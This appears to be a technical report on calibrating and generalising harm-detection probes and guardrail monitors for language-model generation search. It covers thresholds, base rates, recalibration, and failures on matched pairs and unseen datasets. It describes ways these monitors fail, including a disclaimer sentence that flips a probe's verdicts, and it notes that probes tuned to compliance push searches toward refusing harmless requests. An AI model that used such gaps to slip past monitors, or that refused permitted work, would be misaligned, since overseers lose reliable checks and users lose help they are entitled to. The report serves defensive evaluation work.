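Using a fixed threshold demands more of the scores than ranking does. If a search should drop every branch with a risk of harm above 0.5, a score of 0.5 has to correspond to a risk of 0.5. The other scores can be wrong, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point about medical decisions in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. A change to the model can make a threshold unreliable while barely affecting the ranking. Shire and Kim (2026) report one such model update in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. It raised a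 probe's false alarm rate from 1% to 15%, while the probe's AUROC changed by less than 0.006.

Scores need to be calibrated over the whole range if they are used to estimate risk or to compare branches from different prompts. For comparisons between prompts, even good average calibration may not be enough. Suppose branches that score 0.3 have a risk of 0.1 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. If the two prompts are equally common, the score looks perfectly calibrated on average even though it is wrong for both prompts.

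### Measuring calibration

Suppose a probe scores 100 branches, and one rollout from each shows whether it ends in harm.

| Score | Branches | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability curve plots the share of generations that are harmful against the probe's score. For a calibrated probe, the points lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the scores are too high throughout.

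The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of branches in each group. In the table it is 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.18.

The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a safe one. A harmful branch with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while a safe one with that score adds 0.81. The average over all 100 branches is 0.146.

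The next table compares these scores with two alternatives. The first gives every branch a score of 0.18, the overall share of harmful branches. The second replaces each score with the share of harmful branches in its group.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.146 | 0.84 |
| 0.18 for every branch | 0 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| Share harmful in each group | 0 | 0.105 | 0.84 |

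A probe that gives every branch the same score can have a perfect ECE, but a search can't use that score to choose between branches. ECE should therefore never be the only metric reported. The Brier score also rewards a probe for separating harmful branches from harmless ones. *HalluScan* (2026) compared several hallucination detectors and found that the best calibrated one had an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

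Published probes vary widely in calibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes to recognise correct answers to medical questions and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model's forecasts would come true had an ECE of 0.04. The model's own stated confidence had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, but an ECE of 0.09. Probe scores can be too high or too low, and those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) were mostly too low.

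### How the base rate changes a score's meaning

Because harm is usually more common in training data than in real use, a score calibrated on that data has to be converted to the new base rate. Bayes' rule does this with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If half the training cases were harmful, the base-rate odds in training were 1 to 1. If 1% of the new cases are harmful, the new base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

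| Score on half-harmful data | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

The conversion assumes that the mix of harmful and safe cases has changed but the distribution of scores within each group has not. It also needs calibrated scores to start with, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

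A lower base rate also makes an alarm less likely to be correct. For example, a detector might have a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. At a base rate of 12%, 1,000 branches include 120 harmful ones, which cause 114 alarms, and 880 safe ones, which cause 44, so 114 of the 158 alarms (72%) are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 branches produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% are correct.

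A monitor for misbehaving AI agents in *StepShield* (2026) had similar rates to the detector in this example. It caught 95.4% of the misbehaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and about 60% of its alarms were correct at a base rate of 8.1%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows that for half of a detector's alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1%, it must flag harmful cases at 99 times the rate it flags safe ones. For the detector with rates of 95% and 5%, that ratio is 19.

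### Why the base rate moves during a search

Suppose a search starts with 10,000 branches, of which 12% are harmful. It drops every branch that the same detector flags, extends the others and checks them again.

| Round | Branches | Harmful | Alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,580 | 72% |
| 2 | 8,420 | 60 | 475 | 12% |
| 3 | 7,945 | 3 | 400 | 0.7% |

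The detector is equally accurate in every round, but by the third, the search discards about 400 branches to remove three harmful ones. If the search looked for harm and kept the flagged branches, the base rate of harm would rise instead of falling.

The table is based on the assumption that the probe's errors are independent from round to round. But the harmful branches that survive a round are the ones the probe scored too low, and it may well score them too low again.

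The odds formula can't reliably correct for this, because the search has selected branches by their scores. If the search drops every branch scoring above 0.5 and writes no new text, the base rate falls, but branches scoring 0.3 are harmful exactly as often as before, so applying the formula would make their scores wrong. Once the search adds text and scores the branches again, the right correction is usually between zero and the full amount given by the formula. It is safer to sample rollouts from branches that have reached each stage of the search and calibrate the scores for each stage separately.

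### Three ways to recalibrate a probe

Recalibration converts a probe's scores into better probabilities without retraining the probe. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the main methods. All of them need labelled cases from the population the probe will score. These cases must be separate from the training data because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can often fit a thousand training examples perfectly, which makes its scores look far more reliable on those examples than on new text.

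Platt scaling computes σ(az + b), where z is the probe's logit, and fits a and b to the labelled cases. The factor a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and b shifts them all up or down. The base-rate correction is the special case with a = 1 and b = −4.6, which turns a score of 0.8 into 4%. Platt scaling can make this correction only if its input is the logit. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling fitted to the scores themselves can't properly calibrate even a perfect model trained on artificially balanced data.

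Temperature scaling fits a single number T and replaces the score σ(z) with σ(z/T). With T = 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67 and 0.2 becomes 0.33. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so the method can correct overconfidence but not a change in base rate.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, instead of using a formula. It gives the following result for the ten responses from the start of this report.

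| Responses | Original scores | Harmful | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, I, J | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| E, F, G | 0.35 to 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| C, D | 0.65 to 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.85 to 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The method can correct a distortion of almost any shape, but here it assigns a 100% chance of harm based on two responses. It also creates ties, so a search needs another way to break them. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) found that Platt scaling did better on boosted decision trees when there were fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases.

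With only about 100 calibration cases for each model, Mishra and colleagues reduced the ECE of their medical probes from 0.34 to 0.14 using Platt scaling and to 0.23 using isotonic regression. They also had only about 100 test cases. If these were spread evenly over the ten score groups, a perfectly calibrated probe would still show an ECE of about 0.10 by chance, so the true ECE after Platt scaling may be below 0.14.

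For a harm probe, the number of harmful cases matters too. At a base rate of 1%, 2,000 branches include only about 20.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* describes a detector trained to estimate future risk directly. For each prefix of 5 to 15 tokens, the researchers sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1. The training target was the share of continuations that a judge, CalibEval, labelled unsafe. The training prompts were 3,000 harmful requests.

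The detector needs only the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states, so the same detector can work with models that have different internals. At each step it takes the model's 50 most likely next tokens, looks up an embedding for each (a list of numbers that represents the token's text), and averages the embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 70% and "Sure" 30%, the result is a blend of the two embeddings, whichever word the model writes. A fine-tuned Qwen3 8B takes the prompt and these blends as input and estimates the risk.

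The table shows results after ten tokens, averaged over three models and three prompt collections. Both measures compare the estimate with the share of unsafe rollouts.

| Detector | Input | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | Output probabilities | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Text | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| ShieldHead | Last layer's hidden states | 0.273 | 0.171 |
| Truncated polynomial classifiers | Hidden states | 0.592 | 0.585 |
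| Linear probe | Hidden states | 0.597 | 0.519 |

ProbGuard had the best result in every individual comparison except one, where ShieldHead's ECE was slightly lower (0.094 against 0.099). The linear probe's scores differed from the true share of harmful responses by about 60 percentage points on average, possibly because it detected harmful requests that the models then mostly refused.

These figures don't show that hidden states are a poor input. Another experiment, on Qwen3 8B and one collection, trained versions with different inputs on the same rollout targets.

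| Input | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| Text so far | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Output probabilities | 0.025 | 0.014 |

With rollout targets, the version that read hidden states had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.638 for the ordinary linear probe on the same data. The targets therefore probably explain most of ProbGuard's advantage in calibration. Its unusual input seems to matter less, since a version that read plain text did about as well on this model, though worse on Llama 3. However, the hidden-state version had a much higher Brier score, so its predictions were right on average but less accurate for individual prefixes.

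Some of ProbGuard's remaining error comes from the targets. Estimates from 16 rollouts typically differed from estimates based on 128 rollouts by 0.07. The square of that difference is about 0.005, over a third of the Brier score of 0.014.

The detector is also calibrated to its judge. On a labelled test set, CalibEval caught 94.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) discusses a standard correction for such errors:

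true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If CalibEval flags 10% of rollouts, the true share of harmful rollouts is (0.100 − 0.058) / (0.944 − 0.058), or about 5%, but a perfectly trained ProbGuard would still output 10%.

For a search, the main drawback is the extra model, which took 36 seconds to process 1,000 prefixes. Training a linear probe on the same rollout targets would remove the need for that model.

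### False alarms in real user traffic

A threshold depends on the safe cases used to set it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with detectors that score user prompts for attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain messages from real users.

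The next table shows the results for the linear probe. Detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of attack.

| Model | AUROC | False alarms on ToxicChat | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, ToxicChat threshold for 5% | Detected, ToxicChat threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.95 | 19.8% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 0.94 | 12.4% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 16.6% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
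| Vicuna | 0.89 | 16.4% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

The probe raised two to four times as many false alarms as intended, and on WildChat the rate reached 26%. Real users' prompts score higher than tidy instructions, and some of the probe's safe training examples came from Dolly, which probably widened the gap. Setting the threshold using ToxicChat brought false alarms back to roughly 3% to 5%, but the probe then missed many more attacks, because much of its apparent detection rate had depended on a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

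Average performance can also hide sharp jumps in detection between nearby thresholds. On Llama 2, another detector ranked one kind of attack well, with an AUROC of 0.94. It caught only 11% of those attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4% but all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all scored just below the first threshold. A search that drops branches at a fixed score could similarly let through a whole type of harm.

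### Why certifying 5% takes at least 59 safe cases

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks how many safe cases it takes to be 95% confident that a threshold causes at most 5% false alarms. The highest threshold the data can support is the highest score among the safe cases. That threshold is too low only if none of the cases came from the top 5% of all safe scores. For m independent cases, the probability of this is 0.95^m, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so at least 59 safe cases are needed.

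The same calculation gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The conformal thresholds described earlier need only 19 cases for a 5% limit because they keep the rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, rather than with 95% confidence for the set actually used.

With exactly 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest safe score, so the probe may miss a lot of harm. More cases allow a lower threshold, such as the second-highest safe score with 100 cases or the twelfth-highest with 372.

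Even a certified threshold can fail on a different population. In one of Gao's tests, an AI agent read a document containing a planted instruction, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The threshold, meant to limit false alarms to 10%, came from 100 safe cases, which put the true rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, 14 of 75 safe cases (18.67%) set off an alarm. If the new tasks had been like the old ones, a rate this high would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the tasks almost certainly differed in a way that affected the scores.

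The stricter threshold, meant to limit false alarms to 5%, caused none but caught only 2 of 38 harmful cases. A probe that averaged hidden states over the whole request caught none, despite an AUROC of 0.92. In another test, only 23 safe cases were available, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Without one, the probe could not raise any alarms, so it had no false alarms.

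Each case has to be independent of the others. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case, and ten branches of one prompt should too. False alarms add up when a search checks the same branch repeatedly, so the calibration has to use the highest score that each safe branch reaches across all its checks.

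## Do the scores hold up on prompts unlike the training prompts?

Probe scores usually get worse on unfamiliar prompts, and thresholds tend to become unreliable before rankings do. A probe can rank new prompts fairly well even when its old threshold flags nearly all the harmless ones or misses nearly all the harmful ones. Probes have the most trouble separating harmful from harmless requests about the same topic. A similar problem arises in search, because all the branches of a prompt share its topic.

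### What a probe may have learned

A probe can be highly accurate on a test set without detecting harm, because it can rely on any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in that set. Khatri and colleagues report an F1 of 99% on one collection and 83% and 84% on two others, and conclude that a simple boundary in the hidden states separates safe from unsafe text. Harmfulness is only one of several features that could produce such results.

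| What the probe detects | Why it works on an ordinary test | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harm itself | The labels record harm | A new judge defines harm differently |
| Topic | Harmful examples are about hacking, harmless ones about cooking | A security analyst asks how a virus spread |
| Trigger words | "Kill" appears mostly in harmful examples | A programmer wants to kill a frozen process |
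| Form of the request | Harmful examples are commands, harmless ones are questions | Someone asks a harmful question |
| Compliance | Harmful responses comply, safe ones refuse | The model helpfully answers a harmless request |

These features would affect a search differently. The topic and many of the trigger words are the same for every branch of a prompt, but compliance differs between branches. A probe that detects compliance would therefore steer the search towards refusals, even when a helpful answer would do no harm.

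The token at which the probe reads the hidden states also matters. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, with harmfulness appearing first. A probe on the last token of the prompt mostly reads what the model has computed about the request. Once the response has started, the hidden states also reflect whether the model is complying.

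### Harmless requests in a harmful format

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained classifiers on the hidden state at the last token of a prompt, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was nearly always above 98%.

They then trained classifiers on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other collections. The classifiers caught 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. They still accepted 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

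These figures show that the threshold failed, but not whether the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Each test collection was either all harmful or all harmless, so accuracy on it measures only how many prompts scored on the correct side of the threshold. If every HarmBench prompt scored 0.4 and every Dolly prompt 0.1, the AUROC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful prompt. The classifier may also have learned to treat instructions as safe, because the Alpaca prompts were instructions while many of the harmful training prompts were questions. It could then miss the prompts in AdvBench, which are harmful instructions.

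A second experiment tested the role of form more directly. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a request to make a bomb became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
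|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The classifiers flagged most of the harmless prompts that kept the form of harmful ones, but far fewer after those prompts were paraphrased. This is good evidence that the classifiers relied on form. But the rewriting instructions called for similar-sounding words, which produced some odd sentences, and the paraphrase may have removed that oddness along with the form. Wang and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the harmful originals. If the classifiers had missed paraphrased harmful prompts, the evidence that they relied on surface patterns would be even stronger.

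Other checks suggest that the problem affects more than one kind of probe. The accuracy drop was about as large with hidden states from the first, middle or last layer, and with models that had not yet had safety training. Logistic regression and a small neural network were also only about 23% to 30% accurate on the rewrites. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the ordinary tests, so those tests don't require any understanding of harm.

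When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified prompts correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. But the training examples gave the probes easier cues to use than harmfulness.

### Whole datasets the probe has never seen

Probes sometimes remain accurate on new datasets. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on prompts from JailbreakBench caught all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 398 of the 400 in HarmBench, two of the datasets on which Wang and colleagues' classifiers failed. The form of the prompts may again explain the difference, since the paper notes that most prompts in JailbreakBench and AdvBench contain direct action verbs such as "make" and "create".

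A more systematic test is to train the probe on all but one of many datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets and four models. Ordinary tests, which mix all the datasets, gave AUROCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100). A classifier could also identify a prompt's dataset from the hidden states 96.6% of the time, so a probe can easily learn dataset-specific patterns. Of the features the probes relied on most, 28% to 44% were useful only for some of the datasets. But according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), the same study found that these shortcuts did not cause the gap, so its cause remains unclear.

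With 29 datasets, *Latent Undertow* (2026) found a smaller drop, from an AUROC of 0.998 to an average of 0.918 for the best type of probe. But accuracy on the left-out dataset varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary tests. The choice of dataset mattered more than the type of probe, so a probe's result on one new dataset is a poor guide to its result on another.

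Probes do learn more than a prompt's wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes on four models with a text classifier trained on the same XSTest prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average. But their thresholds transferred badly to another collection of prompts, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts.

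Changing the language can have similar effects. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tested English-trained probes on other languages. When the harmless test prompts were hard to tell from harmful ones, the probes did worse in languages with less training text.

### "The Entanglement Wall"

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same topic. One request in a pair might ask for help analysing a malicious program after a break-in, and the other for help deploying it. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The main test set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs.

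The probes used a simple formula. For each prompt, Schwarz took the highest value of each hidden-state number over the prompt's tokens, which gives a list z. He averaged these lists over 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and over 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The score is

v·z, where v = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / length of the difference.

He set the threshold so that 95% of another 100 harmful AdvBench prompts scored above it, then left the formula and threshold unchanged. The five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary data, which consisted of more AdvBench prompts and the harmless part of XSTest. The table shows the results on Twin-70.

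| Model | AUROC | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

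The thresholds flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same thresholds had flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, so a good result on one set of alarming but harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Wang and colleagues' classifiers, however, flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The two studies used different training data, thresholds and ways of reading the prompt.

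The harmful request usually scored higher than its partner, even though the AUROC was much lower than on ordinary data. This can happen when scores vary more between topics than within them. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the harmless request with 0.8 outscores the harmful one with 0.6. The AUROC is therefore only 0.75, and any single threshold makes at least one mistake.

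Part of this within-pair success comes from broad categories. When Schwarz shuffled the partners within each category of request, the harmful request still scored higher 71% to 88% of the time, compared with 83% to 93% for the original pairs.

Choosing a new threshold on some of the pairs helped, but 23% to 33% of decisions on the other pairs were still wrong. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well. More flexible classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts made the opposite mistake, missing 33% to 80% of the harmful requests while flagging 0% to 21% of the harmless ones.

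Classifiers that only counted words or short strings of letters fell even further, one from an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.535 and the other from 0.987 to 0.567. The hidden states therefore carried information about the requested action that these counts did not.

The pairs are artificial and don't show how often such requests occur in real use. Labels from a separate language model matched 94% of Schwarz's labels, but the model classified the two requests as having the same framing in only 72% of pairs. Some pairs may therefore differ in more than the requested action.

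### What compliance detectors read

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a much smaller loss in ranking when only the subject area changed. They tested a probe on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, healthcare and finance. Each case describes a rule and a situation, and the probe classified whether the situation broke the rule. Like Schwarz's probe, it is based on the difference between two averages, but it uses only the last token.

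They fitted the probe and its threshold on one area and tested them on each of the others, for 380 combinations in all.

| | Same area | Different area |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Lowest AUROC of any combination | not applicable | 0.79 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| False alarms, threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile |

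The ranking carried over well, but the threshold was less reliable. The false alarm rate hardly changed with a typical combination, yet it was at least five times the intended rate with the worst 5% of combinations. A user could not have predicted this from the training data.

One possible reason for the good ranking is that different kinds of harmful response rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing the weights behind one type of harmful response also greatly reduced other types. A probe could detect a signal these types share, but the study did not test probes.

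A simpler explanation is that all 20 areas came from one dataset with one format. A word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.896 on it, so most of the labels can be predicted from the wording alone. When Sadhu and colleagues trained on ten datasets and tested on an eleventh, the average AUROC was only 0.728, and a word-count classifier did equally well. Probes trained only on legal and professional compliance data averaged 0.55 on safety data, and those trained only on safety data averaged 0.48 on compliance data, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

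The probe also made almost no use of the rules it was supposed to apply. Deleting the rule from each case changed the AUROC by only 0.003, while deleting the situation and keeping the rule reduced it to 0.563. Sadhu and colleagues then built cases that no detector can solve without combining the rule and the situation. In one, a dormant bank account holds $2,500, and whether the bank may use simplified checks depends on the type of account and on which of two limits the rule assigns to that type. On these cases, the original probe and several dedicated safety classifiers had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.85 on a sample of them. Such a probe can detect that a text sounds like a violation, but a model that reasons is a better judge when the verdict depends on details.

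Adding one sentence in a law-abiding tone to the end of a case reversed the probe's verdict on 72% of the violations it had caught, while a sentence with the opposite verdict at the start made almost no difference. A search that scores branches at their last token could likewise miss a harmful branch that ends with a disclaimer.

### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things between training and testing, and some measured the ranking while others measured decisions at a threshold.

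| Study | Text scored | What was new | Ranking (AUROC) | At the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | Written cases | Subject area | 0.952 → 0.943 | 26% to 31% false alarms in bad cases |
| *Latent Undertow* | Prompts | Dataset | 0.998 → 0.918 | Accuracy varied widely |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts | Dataset | not measured | Caught 0% to 43% of harmful prompts |
| Schwarz | Prompts | Same-topic pairs | 0.996–0.999 → 0.701–0.860 | 69% to 99% false alarms |

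A probe can still rank texts well in a new subject area if violations there sound like those in the original area. A threshold set on the original area can still fail, because all the scores in the new area may be higher or lower. Matched pairs are harder because they remove the topic as a clue, and the remaining signal may be weak. Schwarz's results don't contradict those of Sadhu and colleagues, because a probe that mostly detects how suspicious a text sounds would do well across the 20 subject areas and badly on the matched pairs.

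### From prompts to branches

None of these tests compared unfinished branches of the same prompt, so their lessons for search are indirect. The clearest lesson is that an unfamiliar prompt can push the scores of all its branches above or below a fixed threshold, so that the search drops every branch or none. A search that only ranks the branches avoids this problem if all their scores shift equally.

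It is less certain whether the scores still rank texts correctly on unfamiliar prompts. Schwarz's within-pair results are encouraging, but they compare two different prompts rather than two responses to the same one. Schwarz also tested a detector that compares the hidden states of the first response tokens, up to about 20, with stored examples of harmful and harmless text. It ranked the Twin-70 requests fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 for three models. Its fixed threshold again did badly, flagging 46% to 74% of the harmless requests in Twin-70 and 63% to 70% of those in XSTest. The labels described the requests, so the test doesn't show whether the detector could recognise harmful responses.

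A probe meant to detect harm can easily detect whether a response complies with the request instead, as tests on complete responses show. Sadhu and colleagues scored two collections of responses that either complied with a harmful request or refused it. A probe trained only on legal and professional compliance data separated the complying responses from the refusals with AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.751. A probe trained only on safety data did worse on both collections, with 0.980 and 0.536. A near-perfect score on such a test may therefore reflect the tone of refusals, and it doesn't show that a probe can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one when both comply.

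Sadhu and colleagues also used scores to choose among five complete responses to the same prompt, which is closer to what a search does. On IFEval, a set of prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check, the chosen response followed the instructions 5.2 percentage points more often than a random one. Always choosing the best response would have gained about 23 points. The AUROC within each prompt was only 0.62. On one model it fell to 0.53 and the gain disappeared.

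On questions about regulations, a probe fitted only to the written cases raised the share of responses judged compliant by 11.5 percentage points. The gain was between 2.7 and 14.3 points when other language models judged the responses. The probe's training data included no generated responses, so some of its ranking ability carried over to a new kind of text. But it was scoring finished responses for rule-following, not partial responses for harm.

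A probe can also fail at a stage of the response it was not trained on, as ForeSight's classifier sometimes did at later tokens. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar problem in diffusion language models, which fill in a masked response over many steps instead of writing it left to right. A probe that did well at one step could do much worse at another.

### Matched pairs, broader data and new thresholds

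Training on matched pairs gave the largest improvement. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested them on the rest, AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 on three models. The same classifiers reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one set. However, a word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding hidden states to a text-based classifier did not measurably improve it. The harmful and harmless requests evidently differed in wording, so a probe trained on them may again rely on surface cues.

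For a search, the natural matched pair is two branches of the same prompt, where rollouts from one usually lead to harm and rollouts from the other don't. The topic and form of the request are then identical. The safe branches should include helpful answers so that the probe doesn't learn to recognise refusals instead of harm.

Broader training data also seems to help. Schwarz fitted another probe to 3,008 requests from 43 categories and adjusted it for how the hidden-state values vary together. It scored the harmful request above the harmless one in all 70 Twin-70 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold from the broader data, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, it caught 81% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%. These results are far better than those of the original probes, but Schwarz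 chose the method after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. The new probe also read the prompts in a different format, so the broader data may not explain the whole gain.

Sadhu and colleagues varied the amount of training data in their test on unseen datasets. The average AUROC was 0.556 with ten pairs drawn from the whole pool and 0.615 with 20. With ten pairs from each of the ten training datasets, it was 0.707, close to the 0.728 from all the data. Covering every dataset probably helped, but that test also used five times as many pairs as the 20-pair test, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity.

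The choice of harmless examples also matters. Kramár and colleagues trained on conversations that look as if they are building up to a cyberattack but never become malicious. They then tested for false alarms on traffic from a different Google product than the one used for training. A search developer could similarly hold back whole types of prompt for the final test.

Recalibrating on a new subject area works if the detector already ranks cases there well. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.91 on Sadhu and colleagues' cases, but its threshold suited a different task. Setting a new threshold with ten labelled pairs per area raised its F1 from 0.16 to 0.77. Recalibration helped Schwarz's original probes much less because their scores for the two classes overlapped.

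*Prompted to Discriminate* instead adds an instruction after the prompt that asks the model to classify it, and reads the hidden state there. Probes trained this way ranked prompts from unseen datasets better. The improvement depended little on what the instruction asked the model to look for, and even meaningless category names worked, so the paper does not claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself. In a search, the model would have to process the extra instruction for every branch it scores, separately from the text it is writing. This would take more compute than an ordinary probe, but much less than rollouts.

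## Does a probe trained on one model work on another?

A probe's weights usually don't work on an unrelated model, but they can if one model's hidden states are mapped to the other's. On a quantised or fine-tuned version of the same model, the old weights sometimes work unchanged. The threshold needs rechecking in every case, because changing the model can shift the scores without changing their order.

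### Why copied weights fail

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state its own weight, so it works on another model only if each number plays the same role in both. Hidden states often differ in length, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,560 in Qwen3 4B, so a probe trained on one can't be applied directly to the other. Their scale can also differ, so a probe score that is high for one model may be ordinary for another. Two models can also represent the same feature along different directions, because nothing in training ties a feature to a particular direction.

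Suppose each hidden state in model A consists of two numbers, and the model's probe has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0, so the probe uses only the first number. Model B represents the same four responses with the space rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The table shows the weighted sums before the sigmoid.

| Response | State in A | A's probe on A | State in B | A's probe on B | Rotated probe on B |
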